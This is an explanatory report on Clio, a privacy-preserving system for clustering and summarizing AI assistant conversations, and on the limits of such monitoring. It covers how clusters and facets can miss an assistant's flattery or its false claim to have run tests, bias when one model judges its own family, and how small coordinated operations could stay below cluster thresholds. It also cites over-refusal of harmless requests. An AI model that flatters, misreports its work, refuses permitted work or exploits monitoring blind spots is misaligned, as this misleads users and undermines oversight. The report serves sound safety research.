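# Privacy-Preserving Aggregate Analysis of AI Conversations as a Safety Research Tool

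## What the method is and why it was built

Privacy-preserving aggregate analysis lets an AI developer study the conversations people have with its models when very few of its staff are allowed to read them. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation. Other software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and a description. Staff see the titles, descriptions and sizes of the groups. The best documented system of this kind is Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations". The AI company Anthropic built it to analyze conversations with its assistant, Claude, and published the design in December 2024.

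### Why the record goes unread

Before releasing a model, developers give it prepared questions and tasks, and they hire people to try to provoke it into doing harm. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), the paper that introduces the system, points out that such tests can only find problems somebody thought to look for. Stored conversations show what people actually asked and how the model answered, so they also include uses and failures that no tester imagined.

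Tamkin and colleagues give four reasons why people's conversations with AI assistants mostly go unread. Users tell assistants sensitive things about themselves and their businesses. Reviewing conversations by hand is repetitive and can expose the reviewer to distressing material. Competitors could learn about a company's customers from whatever it releases. Users also send millions of messages a day, far more than any team of people could read.

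Software helps with some of these obstacles more than others. It can process large volumes of conversations cheaply. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Automation also spares human reviewers most of the reading. Commercial secrecy, however, ends only when a company decides to publish, and Tamkin and colleagues concede that publishing Claude's most common uses could hurt Anthropic commercially. Most of the effort in designing Clio went into privacy.

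People outside the companies have less data to work with. Anthropic (2026), announcing a pilot program for external researchers, acknowledges that a handful of labs hold the data on real use. Outsiders can rely on analyses the labs choose to publish, which often address the labs' own questions, or turn to public datasets, which lean toward casual use. The two best known are WildChat, a million conversations that researchers collected by offering free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a website where visitors compare models.

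Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M to see how unrepresentative they are. A large share of WildChat consisted of requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. LMSYS-Chat-1M had a larger proportion of users testing what a model could do and what it would refuse. Coding was common in both, as it was on Claude.ai, but a researcher using only these datasets would still be studying an unusual population. WildChat is still useful because anyone can read it, so researchers can use it to show what Clio does to a conversation.

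### One conversation, step by step

One WildChat user wrote, "how can solve gpu consume when use trainer.train for finetuning llm". The user is fine-tuning a large language model (training an existing model further on new examples), and the job is using too much of the GPU, the processor that does the heavy computation. Tamkin and colleagues show what happened to this question at each stage.

Clio first gives the transcript to a small, inexpensive model with a question, in this case what the user's overall request was. The model generates an answer of one or two sentences. Here, it was that the user wanted code or guidance on reducing GPU consumption while fine-tuning a large language model. The answer omits the user's broken English and "trainer.train", the specific command that was causing trouble.

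An answer like this is a *facet*, an attribute that Clio records for each conversation. An ordinary program can compute some facets, such as the number of turns. Others, such as the language the user wrote in or a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation looks, require a model. Clio then groups and labels the conversations by their summaries, without going back to the original text.

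Clio then turns each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Its embedding model produces 768 numbers per summary, which serve as the coordinates of a point in a 768-dimensional space. Summaries with similar meanings get points close together. A request to "train a model with less memory" would probably be near the GPU question, even though they share few words.

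*Clustering* then divides the points into groups. Clio uses a standard algorithm called k-means, where k is the number of groups the analyst wants:

1. The algorithm places k centers among the points.
2. It assigns each point to the nearest center.
3. It moves each center to the average position of the points assigned to it.
4. It repeats the assigning and moving until little changes.

The clustering algorithm groups conversations without preset topics, so it can reveal a kind of conversation for which no one had written a category. A *classifier*, by contrast, sorts text into categories that somebody chose beforehand, such as "harmful" and "harmless". Anthropic also runs classifiers on Claude's conversations, and they have mistakenly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons as harmful.

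A larger model then names each cluster. It receives 50 summaries drawn at random from the cluster and 50 from just outside it, and writes a short title and a two-sentence description that distinguish the first set from the second. The GPU question ended up in a cluster titled "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation".

A large run produces thousands of clusters, too many to browse, so Clio organizes them into a hierarchy. It embeds the clusters' titles and descriptions, has a model propose broader headings, puts each cluster under the heading that fits best, and repeats this until there are a few dozen headings at the top. The cluster containing the GPU question went under "Implement and explain machine learning algorithms and models", which went under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

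An analyst learns almost nothing from the top heading. Another WildChat user's request for everyday concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real" ended up under the same heading. Most of the usable information is in the lower levels.

Analysts explore the result as a map or a tree. They can color the clusters by any other facet, for instance to see which topics are unusually common in Spanish or where Claude refuses most often.

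### Where privacy comes in

Privacy rules usually start from personally identifiable information: names, addresses, phone numbers and other details that can single a person out. Tamkin and colleagues use a wider definition, which also covers anything that could identify a small group or a specific organization, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. Clio has four layers of protection against such details reaching an analyst, in this order:

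1. The prompt for the conversation summary instructs the model to leave private information out.
2. An *aggregation threshold* removes every cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. The prompt for the cluster's title and description repeats the instruction to leave private information out.
4. A *privacy auditor*, which is a model with instructions to score text for identifying details, checks each title and description, and Clio drops the clusters that contain such details.

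These layers belong to the version Anthropic uses for research. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes a "different version" that the company runs for safety work, in which a small number of authorized staff can trace results back to accounts.

### Where the method came from

Researchers sorted large text collections by machine long before Clio. Classic topic models looked for words that tend to occur together. Later tools, such as the popular package BERTopic, embedded the texts and clustered the embeddings, much as Clio does, but labeled the clusters with keywords. In *Concept Induction*, Lam, Teoh and colleagues (2024) show how uninformative these keywords can be to an analyst. On a set of misogynistic social media posts, BERTopic produced topics such as "women, power, female". That label is accurate enough, but it doesn't indicate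 what the posts claim about women in power.

Their own tool, LLooM, uses a language model to condense each text into bullet points. The software embeds and clusters the bullet points, and a second model looks for patterns in each cluster and writes a name and a test question for each one. A model then applies each test question to every text in the collection. On the same posts, LLooM produced concepts like "Criticism of traditional gender roles". In four trial analyses, its concepts covered 93% of the texts on average, compared with 77.7% for BERTopic's topics.

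Two other systems from the same period are similar. Atlas, a text-mapping tool from the company Nomic, arranges embeddings into a hierarchy of clusters and has a language model label each one. *TnT-LLM* (Wan, Safavi and colleagues, 2024), a project led from Microsoft, also begins with summaries but does not cluster them. Instead, a model reads the summaries in batches, drafting a list of categories and revising it as it goes, and a small classifier then sorts the remaining conversations. Microsoft has applied this method to conversations with its Copilot assistant after removing identifying details.

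Tamkin and colleagues do not claim to have invented the core techniques, but they do describe their work as the first in-depth analysis of direct traffic on a major AI assistant. That description needs qualifying, because in their survey of earlier work they cite researchers who had already sorted 80,000 Bing Copilot conversations into 25 categories. Clio's novelty is easier to defend on the basis of its privacy layers and its scale, since it covered millions of conversations.

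Clio's privacy layers also make bad labels harder to catch. An analyst using LLooM can open any concept and read the texts a model has filed under it, but a researcher using Clio on private conversations has to trust the label or rely on someone else's checks.

Anthropic kept developing the tool and announced in August 2026 that Clio was now called Anthropic Insights. Earlier work generally uses the older name.

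### Misuse and misbehavior

Clio's builders wanted to learn what people do with Claude. Half of the paper is about ordinary use. In a sample of a million conversations from October 2024, for example, web and mobile app development was the largest category, at just over 10%. The other half is about safety, mostly *misuse*, meaning users' attempts to do something harmful or forbidden with the model. Anthropic's staff ran Clio after launching a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, and again in the months before the 2024 US elections, to look for abuse they had not foreseen.

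Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the blog post that introduced the system, describes an example of misuse from late September 2024, when the company found a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. The pattern across accounts broke the rules even though no single conversation did, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

*Misbehavior* is a fault in the model's own conduct, such as deceiving the user, flattering them, or taking actions that go beyond its instructions. The Clio paper has no example, so this one is imaginary. A user who sounds proud of a business plan asks for a frank opinion of it. The plan's costs exceed its revenue, but the assistant praises the plan and doesn't mention the problem. The user has done nothing wrong and may be pleased with the answer.

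Clustering can bring the spam conversations together because the evidence was in the requests, and many of them were alike. The request for an opinion on a business plan is ordinary, and the flattery is in the assistant's reply. If Clio groups conversations by what the user asked for, this one joins a cluster about feedback on business plans, alongside all those in which the assistant answered honestly. To find the flattery, someone has to think of it beforehand and write a facet, called a *directed question*, that checks the assistant's reply for it.

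Clio's design allows directed questions, since an analyst can turn almost any question into a facet. The four facet prompts that Tamkin and colleagues published in 2024 instead covered the user's request, the language, the task the user gave the AI, and how concerning the conversation was overall.

Refusals were a partial exception. In *Clio*, a blog post from launch day, Willison (2024) quotes a team member explaining that staff could use clusters with high refusal rates to find topics on which Claude was turning down harmless requests. The company then hired people to write new training examples on those topics, without using the conversations. Turning down a harmless request is a fairly mild fault in the model and among the easiest to detect, because a refusal is explicit in the transcript, whereas flattery can look just like a sincere compliment.

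## What a conversation summary keeps and what it leaves out

Clio groups and labels conversations using only their facets, so the analyst never sees a detail that no facet records. The four prompts that Tamkin and colleagues published show which details are likely to be lost.

### From transcript to two sentences

Clio first converts each transcript to a standard format, with special handling for images, metadata, hidden instructions and *function calls*, the commands an assistant sends to other software. The analyst can then narrow the sample with a *screener*, in which a model answers a yes-or-no question about each conversation and Clio keeps only those that fit. For the 2024 US elections, the question was whether a conversation related to US politics or voting "at all (even if only loosely)". Such a broad question lets in irrelevant conversations but makes Clio less likely to discard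 ones the analyst needs.

The remaining conversations go to the *extractor*, which in 2024 ran on the model Claude 3 Haiku. When a facet needs an open-ended answer, the prompt limits it to two sentences in English and forbids personal information and proper nouns, though some identifying details get through. The prompt also tells the model to assume neither good nor bad faith, to be specific about anything harmful, and to avoid mentioning "Claude/the chatbot". That last instruction probably exists to save words, since Claude is in every conversation, but it discourages the model from describing what the assistant did. Still, one sample answer in the prompt mentions that advice about a dishwasher took several attempts, and another mentions that the AI refused to explain how to make anthrax.

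Clio also supplies the opening words of some answers, a technique called *prefilling*. The answer for the request facet starts with "The user's overall request for the assistant is to", so the model can only finish a sentence about the user. The answer for the task facet starts with "The task is to". The language facet lists the human languages in the conversation.

The fourth facet, the concern score, is a rating "from a safety perspective", and the prompt gives an example of each score from 1 to 5. A chat about favorite books is a 1, a heated but civil political debate is a 2, possible self-harm is a 4, and explicit threats of violence are a 5. All the examples describe the subject of the conversation or the user's state of mind. A model could give a high score to a conversation in which the assistant lied, but none of the examples suggests that it should.

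Some of the summaries that Tamkin and colleagues made from WildChat keep little of the assistant's reply. One user pasted in a multiple-choice question about the American colonists' grievances against England. The summary mentions multiple-choice questions on colonial history, but not whether the assistant answered correctly. In the conversation about things that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real", the summary lists time, money, rights and beauty, none of which the user had mentioned. These presumably came from the assistant's reply, so a summary of the user's request can include content from the reply without recording whether the reply was good.

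### A false claim, recorded three ways

Suppose a programmer pastes a function that misreads dates into a chat, along with its 14 tests. The programmer asks the assistant to fix the function and make sure the tests pass. The assistant has no way of running code in this chat. It rewrites the function anyway and reports that all 14 tests pass, and the programmer thanks it and leaves. Here is what three facets might record about this invented conversation:

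| Facet | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Request | What is the user's overall request for the assistant? | The user's overall request for the assistant is to fix a function that misreads dates and confirm that its tests pass. |
| Concern score | How concerning or potentially harmful is this conversation, from 1 to 5? | 1 |
| Directed question | Does the assistant claim to have done something it did not do? | Yes |

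If the assistant had admitted that it couldn't run the tests, the request summary would still be accurate and the concern score would still be 1. Only the answer to the directed question would change.

Even then, the model answering the question has to recognize that no tests were run, which requires a complete transcript. Anthropic's researchers ignored files and attachments in their study of emotional conversations (*Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”*, 2025). If test results were in a file that the extractor never received, an honest report of them would look the same as an invented one.

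That study included two directed questions about Claude's conduct. The first was whether Claude pushed back against, or refused to comply with, anything the user said or requested. The second was whether Claude redirected the user to experts or authoritative sources, such as therapists, hotlines and lawyers. Both behaviors are visible in the assistant's words. Invented test results are harder to identify because the model must compare a claim with what happened, and flattery is harder still because the model must decide whether the praise was deserved.

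The wording of the question strongly affects the summary. In its guidance for outside researchers, *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic warns that Claude will answer a question about every conversation, even when the conversation doesn't support an answer. If asked about a user's attitude to running, Claude might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers sedentary activities. It will also find something to criticize if asked to critique a conversation in which Claude behaved well. If the question in the table were "What did the assistant misrepresent?", it would lead to accusations against honest assistants too. Anthropic recommends offering an explicit "nothing notable" answer or first using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations.

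A badly worded question is as hard to catch as a bad cluster label. In the 2026 pilot program, Anthropic withheld all the results for one facet from researchers at Oxford because it strongly suspected that a misphrased prompt had made the results misleading. Anthropic's own staff refine their questions over weeks. The outside teams tested theirs on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the text. But Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's conversations.

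### What the accuracy checks covered

Tamkin and colleagues had people compare 200 conversations with their summaries. Half were a random sample from Claude.ai, and half were conversations whose last turn Anthropic's safety tools had flagged as potentially harmful. The reviewers found 96% of the summaries accurate, with 93% for the random conversations and 98% for the flagged ones. Because the random sample had only 100 conversations, the true accuracy for that group could plausibly be from about 86% to 97%.

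Most of the errors were in long conversations that covered several topics. Their summaries left out some of the user's requests but usually kept any harmful ones. This is useful for finding misuse, but a summary could easily omit an assistant's lapse on an ordinary topic. Anthropic estimated in 2026 that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics.

The reviewers also gave the same 200 conversations concern scores, and the Spearman correlation between their scores and the model's was 0.84. This statistic measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the conversations, with 1 meaning the same order. Tamkin and colleagues chose it because they use the scores for comparison, so it doesn't matter if the model consistently gives higher scores than people do. The correlation is probably somewhat higher than it would be for a sample in which almost everything is harmless,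 because a sample that is half flagged conversations is easier to put in order. It is also unclear which model produced the scores, since the paper's main text attributes them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the appendix lists Claude 3 Haiku as the extractor.

None of this tested whether Clio can detect misbehavior. The reviewers judged whether a summary "accurately reflects the exchange", and the request summary in the table would pass. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 guidance that the published accuracy figures apply to facets about the topic of a conversation, and that nobody should cite them to support facets that judge the model's behavior or the user's emotional state.

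Anthropic validated one question about behavior for its 2025 study. Three people labeled 11 conversations, settled their disagreements, and then labeled more, for a total of 100. When asked whether Claude had pushed back in a conversation, Claude gave the same answer as the labelers 89.8% of the time. How good that agreement rate is depends on how common pushback was. If only 10 of the 100 conversations contained any, a program that always answered "no" would have agreed with the labelers 90% of the time.

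### When one Claude model judges another

The model that writes Clio's facets comes from the same developer as the assistant whose conversations it reads. This probably matters little for facets about what the user wanted, but it could matter more for facets about whether the assistant behaved well. In that case the model is acting as a *judge*, and model judges often show *self-preference*, a tendency to rate their own output, or that of related models, too generously.

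The experiments closest to Clio's directed questions are those of Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, because their judges also gave yes-or-no verdicts on one criterion at a time. Twelve models produced answers and judged one another's. For two of the three sets of tasks, a program could establish the truth: IFEval, with instructions such as using no commas, and LiveCodeBench, with tests that a piece of code must pass. The researchers took the cases in which an answer had really failed a criterion and counted how often each judge passed it anyway. They then calculated a ratio:

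*share of its own failures that the judge passes ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it passes*

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and about 20 for OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio is probably that high partly because the model rarely passed other models' bad code. On IFEval, neither Claude model's ratio was clearly different from 1.

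The third set, HealthBench, consists of medical conversations with criteria written by people, many of which require judgment. The ratios for Sonnet and Haiku were 0.93 and 0.90, so if anything they judged themselves slightly more harshly, while GPT-5's was 1.54. Because no program could determine the correct answers, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. They point out that this makes self-preference look smaller than it is.

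A ratio like 1.78 would distort a study more if the judge misses many faults in general. A judge that misses 5% of unrelated models' faults would miss about 9% of its own, which is tolerable, but one that misses 40% would miss about 71%. Judges probably often miss flattery and subtle deception.

Two further results are a concern for directed questions about misbehavior. On HealthBench, self-preference was stronger for negative criteria, which count against an answer if the judge finds the fault they describe. On IFEval, it was slightly stronger when the judge received one criterion at a time, as in Clio, than when it received them all together. Removing the criteria doesn't help. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), seven of eight judges still ranked their own medical answers too high without them.

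Clio's extractor is usually a different Claude model from the one that held the conversation. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favor text from other models in their family, using four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. No judge rated its own text. The study compared the support each family's answers received from that family's judge with the support the same answers received from the other judges, so that a family would not look biased just because it wrote better answers. All four judges favored their own family, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. Judges also found text from their own family easier to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

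Other results are less consistent. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to their own families but Llama judges did not, whereas Awuni and colleagues found a preference in four families, including Llama. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests responses to child-safety risks, found no strong pattern of judges excusing their own family. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of psychological safety in chatbots, Google's Gemini scored its own replies almost a point higher than GPT-5 and Claude did, but Claude was the harshest judge of the three overall.

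Claude's harshness fits Anthropic's warning that Claude tends to name a problem even when it is minor. This doesn't cancel out self-preference, because false alarms from ordinary conversations don't make up for the real faults that self-preference hides. A study could find a believable rate of misbehavior and still be counting the wrong conversations.

### Other judges and human readers

A judge can also miss a fault without favoring any model. A model that writes faulty code because it misunderstood the problem may well misunderstand it again when it judges the code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they share a developer or a base architecture. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, so replacing a weak judge with a strong one may not make its errors more independent.

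One remedy for self-preference is to add judges from other families. When Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges from five families on IFEval, self-preference fell but did not disappear. Large panels also provide less independent evidence than they appear to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculate that their ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one.

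Using another developer's model as the judge also changes the standard applied. For failures to keep appropriate boundaries, *aipsy-judge* reports flag rates of 28.6% with GPT-5 as the judge, 19.5% with Claude and 5.4% with Gemini. An analyst could change the measured rate of misbehavior fivefold by changing the judge. Using a competitor's model also creates a privacy problem, because it ordinarily means sending raw conversations outside Anthropic's servers, where all of them stayed in the 2026 pilot. Anthropic could avoid this by running an open-weight model itself.

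Some errors in model judgments show up only in comparison with human judgments. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that model judges' ratings of a model's behavior tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same behavior did not. Adding more model judges wouldn't expose this, because they share the bias. The self-descriptions came from a questionnaire, so the finding doesn't directly show that a judge would accept a false report about 14 tests, but it is a reason to check.

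Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. For a directed question, these would be conversations in which people have established what the assistant did, with enough bad ones to measure how many the judge misses. Anthropic's 100 conversations from 2025 were a start, but they came from users who had opted in to sharing data, for instance by submitting feedback or reporting a bug, and may not be typical. WildChat is easier to obtain, but its replies come from OpenAI's models, so testing a question there would not reveal any leniency Claude might show toward its own family of models.

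## Grouping conversations into clusters or fixed categories

Clio groups conversations by one of the extracted facets, and the analyst's choice of facet determines which conversations end up together. Tamkin and colleagues mention that an analyst could summarize the user's prompting style instead of the topic. A curt question about taxes might then share a cluster with a curt one about sourdough. For most of the results in their paper, they group conversations by what the user wanted.

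### How k-means divides the points

With each summary as a point in 768 dimensions, k-means tries to place k centers so that this sum is as small as possible:

*J = ‖x₁ − m₁‖² + ‖x₂ − m₂‖² + … + ‖xₙ − mₙ‖²*

Here n is the number of conversations, xᵢ is the point for conversation i, and mᵢ is the center of the cluster that contains it. The double bars mean distance, so each term is the squared distance from one conversation to its center. Many conversations share the same center, since there are only k centers.

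Neither assigning the points to their nearest centers nor moving the centers can increase J. The algorithm stops when neither step reduces J any further, but the resulting division may not be the best possible one, and starting from different centers can produce different clusters.

Four points on a line, at 1, 2, 9 and 10, show how k affects J. With one cluster, the center is at 5.5 and J is 65. With two, the centers are at 1.5 and 9.5 and J drops to 1. With four, J is 0, but every point is alone and the grouping is useless. Since adding clusters can lower J all the way to 0, an analyst can't choose k just by minimizing J.

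Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations as a continuum without clear gaps, but report that k-means still works "surprisingly well" for finding neighborhoods in it. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so an unusual one joins whichever cluster is nearest.

Anthropic adjusts k, the number of clusters, to the size of the dataset, sometimes using many thousands, but keeps the exact values secret. Someone who knew them could work out how small a coordinated operation would have to be to avoid forming its own cluster. For example, if Clio divided a million conversations into 2,000 clusters, the average cluster would have 500 conversations. A spam network with 30 conversations in the sample would probably be grouped into a larger cluster about marketing, and an operator who knew this could keep the network that small.

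Because of this secrecy, if Anthropic reports finding no sign of some activity in a run, outsiders can't calculate how common the activity would have had to be to show up.

### How a model names a cluster

To name a cluster, a model compares 50 summaries from the cluster with the 50 summaries from other clusters that are closest to its center, and so most easily confused with the cluster's own.

Suppose a cluster consists of requests to fix errors in spreadsheet formulas. A model given only summaries of those requests might name the cluster "Help users fix errors", which would fit thousands of other conversations. If the model is also given neighboring summaries about errors in Python programs and database queries, it should be more likely to mention spreadsheets in the name.

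The prompt limits the name to ten words. It gives "Generate blog spam for gambling websites" as a good name and "Write erotic content" as one that is too general. The name must also reflect most of the summaries "rather than reflecting only one or two". This is a sensible rule for naming a group, but a rare behavior will be missing from the name even if the model's input happens to include an example.

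To check the results, people at Anthropic reviewed 5,904 conversations in 183 clusters. They judged the titles accurate for 99% of the clusters made from random Claude.ai conversations and 96% of those made from conversations that safety tools had flagged. The inaccurate titles for flagged conversations usually described the type of harm too generically. These errors are a problem because an analyst looking for abuse relies on the titles to decide which clusters to investigate.

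On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. Many of these nearly fit, such as a stock analysis request in a cluster about business case studies.

### From a thousand clusters to ten headings

Clio builds its hierarchy from the bottom up, and the analyst decides how many levels it should have and how many headings should be at the top. A formula sets the target for each level in between:

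*clusters at one level ÷ clusters at the level below = (top clusters ÷ base clusters)^(1/(L − 1))*

L is the number of levels, including the base. With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top clusters and three levels, the right-hand side is (10 ÷ 1,000)^(1/2), or 0.1, so each level should have a tenth as many clusters as the one below it (1,000, then 100, then 10).

To get from 1,000 clusters to 100, Clio goes through these steps:

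1. It embeds the clusters' names and descriptions and uses k-means to sort them into neighborhoods of about 40, because the full list may be too long for the model to read at once. Here that makes 25 neighborhoods.
2. For each neighborhood, a Claude model proposes broader headings. It also sees the nearest clusters outside the neighborhood, so that a theme on the border isn't counted twice or missed.
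3. The model merges similar proposals from different neighborhoods, aiming for 100 headings in total. The prompt allows anything from half to one and a half times the target.
4. The model puts each of the 1,000 clusters under the heading that fits best. Clio shuffles the list of headings each time, since the order could influence the choice.
5. The model renames each heading to suit the clusters that ended up under it.

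Clio then repeats the process to get from 100 to 10. In the prompts for proposing and merging headings, clusters describing harmful behavior are "slightly preferred". This should help keep misuse visible at higher levels, but only if the base clusters mention it.

Every cluster must go somewhere, even if no heading suits it. In the manual review, 97% of the higher-level titles matched their contents.

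### Recovering topics that were known in advance

The manual reviews tested each stage separately. To see how errors add up across stages, Tamkin and colleagues created 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. They wrote 20 broad categories by hand, such as financial planning, and had Claude divide them into narrower ones, write user requests for each, and continue the conversations. The requests were in 15 languages and varied in length and tone.

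Clio summarized and clustered these conversations without access to the categories. The researchers then gave it the 20 correct categories and had it assign each cluster to one. It placed 94% of the conversations correctly, compared with the 5% expected from random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

Accuracy was 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 concerning topics, such as making illegal drugs. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's evasiveness probably caused part of the drop, both when it wrote the conversations and when it processed them. Some categories also overlapped, so a conversation about a fringe medical theory could reasonably go under conspiracy theories or pseudoscientific health practices.

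Both figures probably overstate how well Clio would do on real conversations. Claude wrote each artificial conversation to fit a single category, whereas real users change the subject. Clio also normally has to invent its own headings. The researchers tested this on the same data, but judged the results by eye and gave no accuracy figure. Most of the headings were sensible. The largest heading for requests about academic cheating was "assist with academic cheating and avoiding detection". But many questions about geopolitics ended up under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

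The categories averaged more than 900 conversations each, so the test shows little about how well Clio handles rare topics. Every category was also a topic, so the 94% score for recovering what users asked about is no evidence that Clio can group conversations by how the assistant behaved.

### Behavior that is spread across topics

Suppose an assistant flatters the user in 0.5% of a million conversations, or 5,000 cases. Clio sorts the conversations by topic into 2,000 clusters of 500, and the flattery is spread evenly among them, so each cluster has two or three cases. One cluster is about cover letters and another is about wedding speeches, but none is about flattery, and an analyst could read all 2,000 titles without suspecting it. At the 3% error rate from the manual review, a typical cluster would also have about 15 misplaced conversations, several times the number of flattering ones.

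The naming step wouldn't help. A random sample of 50 summaries from such a cluster has only about a one-in-four chance of including at least one summary of a flattering conversation, and that summary would describe the user's request.

A directed question avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the clusters. If a model answers "Did the assistant flatter the user?" correctly for all million conversations, it finds all 5,000 cases. But models make mistakes, and when a behavior is this rare, even a low false positive rate matters. A model that wrongly answered "yes" for 1% of the other conversations would add 9,950 false cases to the 5,000 real ones.

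At the prices in the 2024 estimate, asking a yes-or-no question about a million conversations would cost roughly $330. That estimate came to $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, including $45 for a small model to read and summarize them. It is probably somewhat low, because it allows for only a million tokens (the word fragments that models process) when naming clusters. Naming 1,000 clusters from 100 summaries each, at 100 tokens per summary, should take ten million tokens. Correcting this raises the estimate to about $76, still less than a tenth of a cent per conversation.

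An analyst can also combine the two approaches by coloring the map of clusters according to answers to the directed question. Suppose the flattery isn't spread evenly. In each of ten clusters about feedback on people's own writing and business plans, the assistant flatters the user in 100 of the 500 conversations. Those ten clusters account for 1,000 of the 5,000 cases, and the rest have about two each. The ten would stand out at 20%, compared with about 0.4% elsewhere. The analyst would learn where the assistant flatters people most often, which the overall total of 5,000 couldn't show.

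Tamkin and colleagues did something similar to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. In a sample of 500,000 conversations, they compared each cluster's average concern score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements were more useful because they showed that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The researchers could find this without suspecting translation beforehand, although they did have to decide to measure how concerning the conversations were.

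Coloring therefore solves only part of the problem, because it can show where a behavior unexpectedly occurs only if someone has already written a question about that behavior. If the behavior is spread evenly, every cluster has the same color and the map adds no information beyond the total. Small numbers can also mislead. If every conversation had the same 0.5% chance of flattery, about 28 of the 2,000 clusters would contain seven or more cases by luck. An analyst who looked only at the brightest clusters might invent an explanation for them.

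Another option is to cluster only the conversations where the answer was "yes". A new facet could describe how the assistant flattered the user, and Clio could group the 5,000 descriptions. One cluster might contain praise for weak business plans and another agreement with dubious medical theories. This would give more detail about the behavior than a count or a map.

### Categories chosen in advance

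Other developers' studies often sort conversations into preexisting categories. Unlike open-ended clusters, these categories can't reveal unforeseen uses.

Fixed categories are easier to compare, though. Clio's clusters can change from one run to the next, and several clusters in the same run may describe the same activity, so the size of a single cluster is a poor measure of how common that activity is. A fixed list stays the same from month to month, and other researchers can reuse it. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), for instance, adapts twelve health-related purposes from a Microsoft study of Copilot and applies them to ChatGPT users in four Global South countries.

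The list in that study includes an option for messages about health or fitness that fit no other category. Such an option at least shows how much the list fails to cover. Someone would have to read or cluster those messages to find out what they are about.

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) uses only fixed categories, while Microsoft's *How people use Copilot for Health* (2026) is closer to Clio. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a study of the privacy weaknesses of such systems, describes how both work. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) explains that Google's system uses clusters first and then fixed categories.

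| Study | How conversations get their labels | Smallest group reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *How People Use ChatGPT* | After software removes identifying details, five classifiers choose from fixed lists of up to 333 labels each | 100 users |
| Microsoft, *How people use Copilot for Health* | After software removes identifying details, a language model summarizes the conversations, groups them and names the groups | No figure in Annamalai and colleagues' description |
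| Google, ATLAS | Software clusters summaries, and a model matches each cluster to official lists of jobs, work tasks and everyday activities | 10 users for a cluster, 25 for a task, 50 for an occupation |

ATLAS covers 14.7 million interactions with Google's Gemini models from two weeks in April 2026. A classifier first separates work from everything else. After clustering, a model matches the work clusters to O*NET, a US database that breaks occupations down into tasks, and the other clusters to the categories of the American Time Use Survey. Google's researchers tested the process on artificial conversations with known categories, measured how often human raters agreed with one another and with the model, and had people approve or reject the model's labels. They report that the classifiers did at least as well as human experts in these tests but warn that the most detailed categories are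 less certain than the broad ones.

ATLAS labels whole clusters, so every conversation in a cluster gets the same occupation or task. A lawyer's question grouped with students' questions will be counted as a student's. OpenAI's classifiers avoid this error because they don't use clusters, but they can't detect a use that isn't on their lists.

Anthropic has also used Clio with fixed categories. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) mapped more than four million Claude.ai conversations to occupational tasks and found that 36% of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. The figure in ATLAS is about 30%, but Iscenko and colleagues caution that the two aren't entirely comparable, partly because the samples differ and partly because Google's stricter privacy rules remove more of the small groups.

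Even when studies use the same official list of tasks, their other categories can differ. Handa and colleagues classified 43% of Claude usage as automation, meaning that the AI fulfilled a request with minimal human involvement. In ATLAS, attempts to automate a task from end to end made up less than 10% of Gemini conversations about non-routine cognitive work, such as testing hypotheses or creative design. Claude and Gemini have different users, and the ATLAS figure covers only one kind of work, but "end to end" is also a stricter standard than "minimal human involvement". The same problem would arise in safety studies of "flattery" or "deception", and two developers could report very different rates for models that behave alike.

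The ATLAS categories describe what people use AI for, but Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show how effective an interaction was. A conversation in which Gemini gave a mechanic dangerous wiring advice would count toward the same task as one in which the advice was sound.

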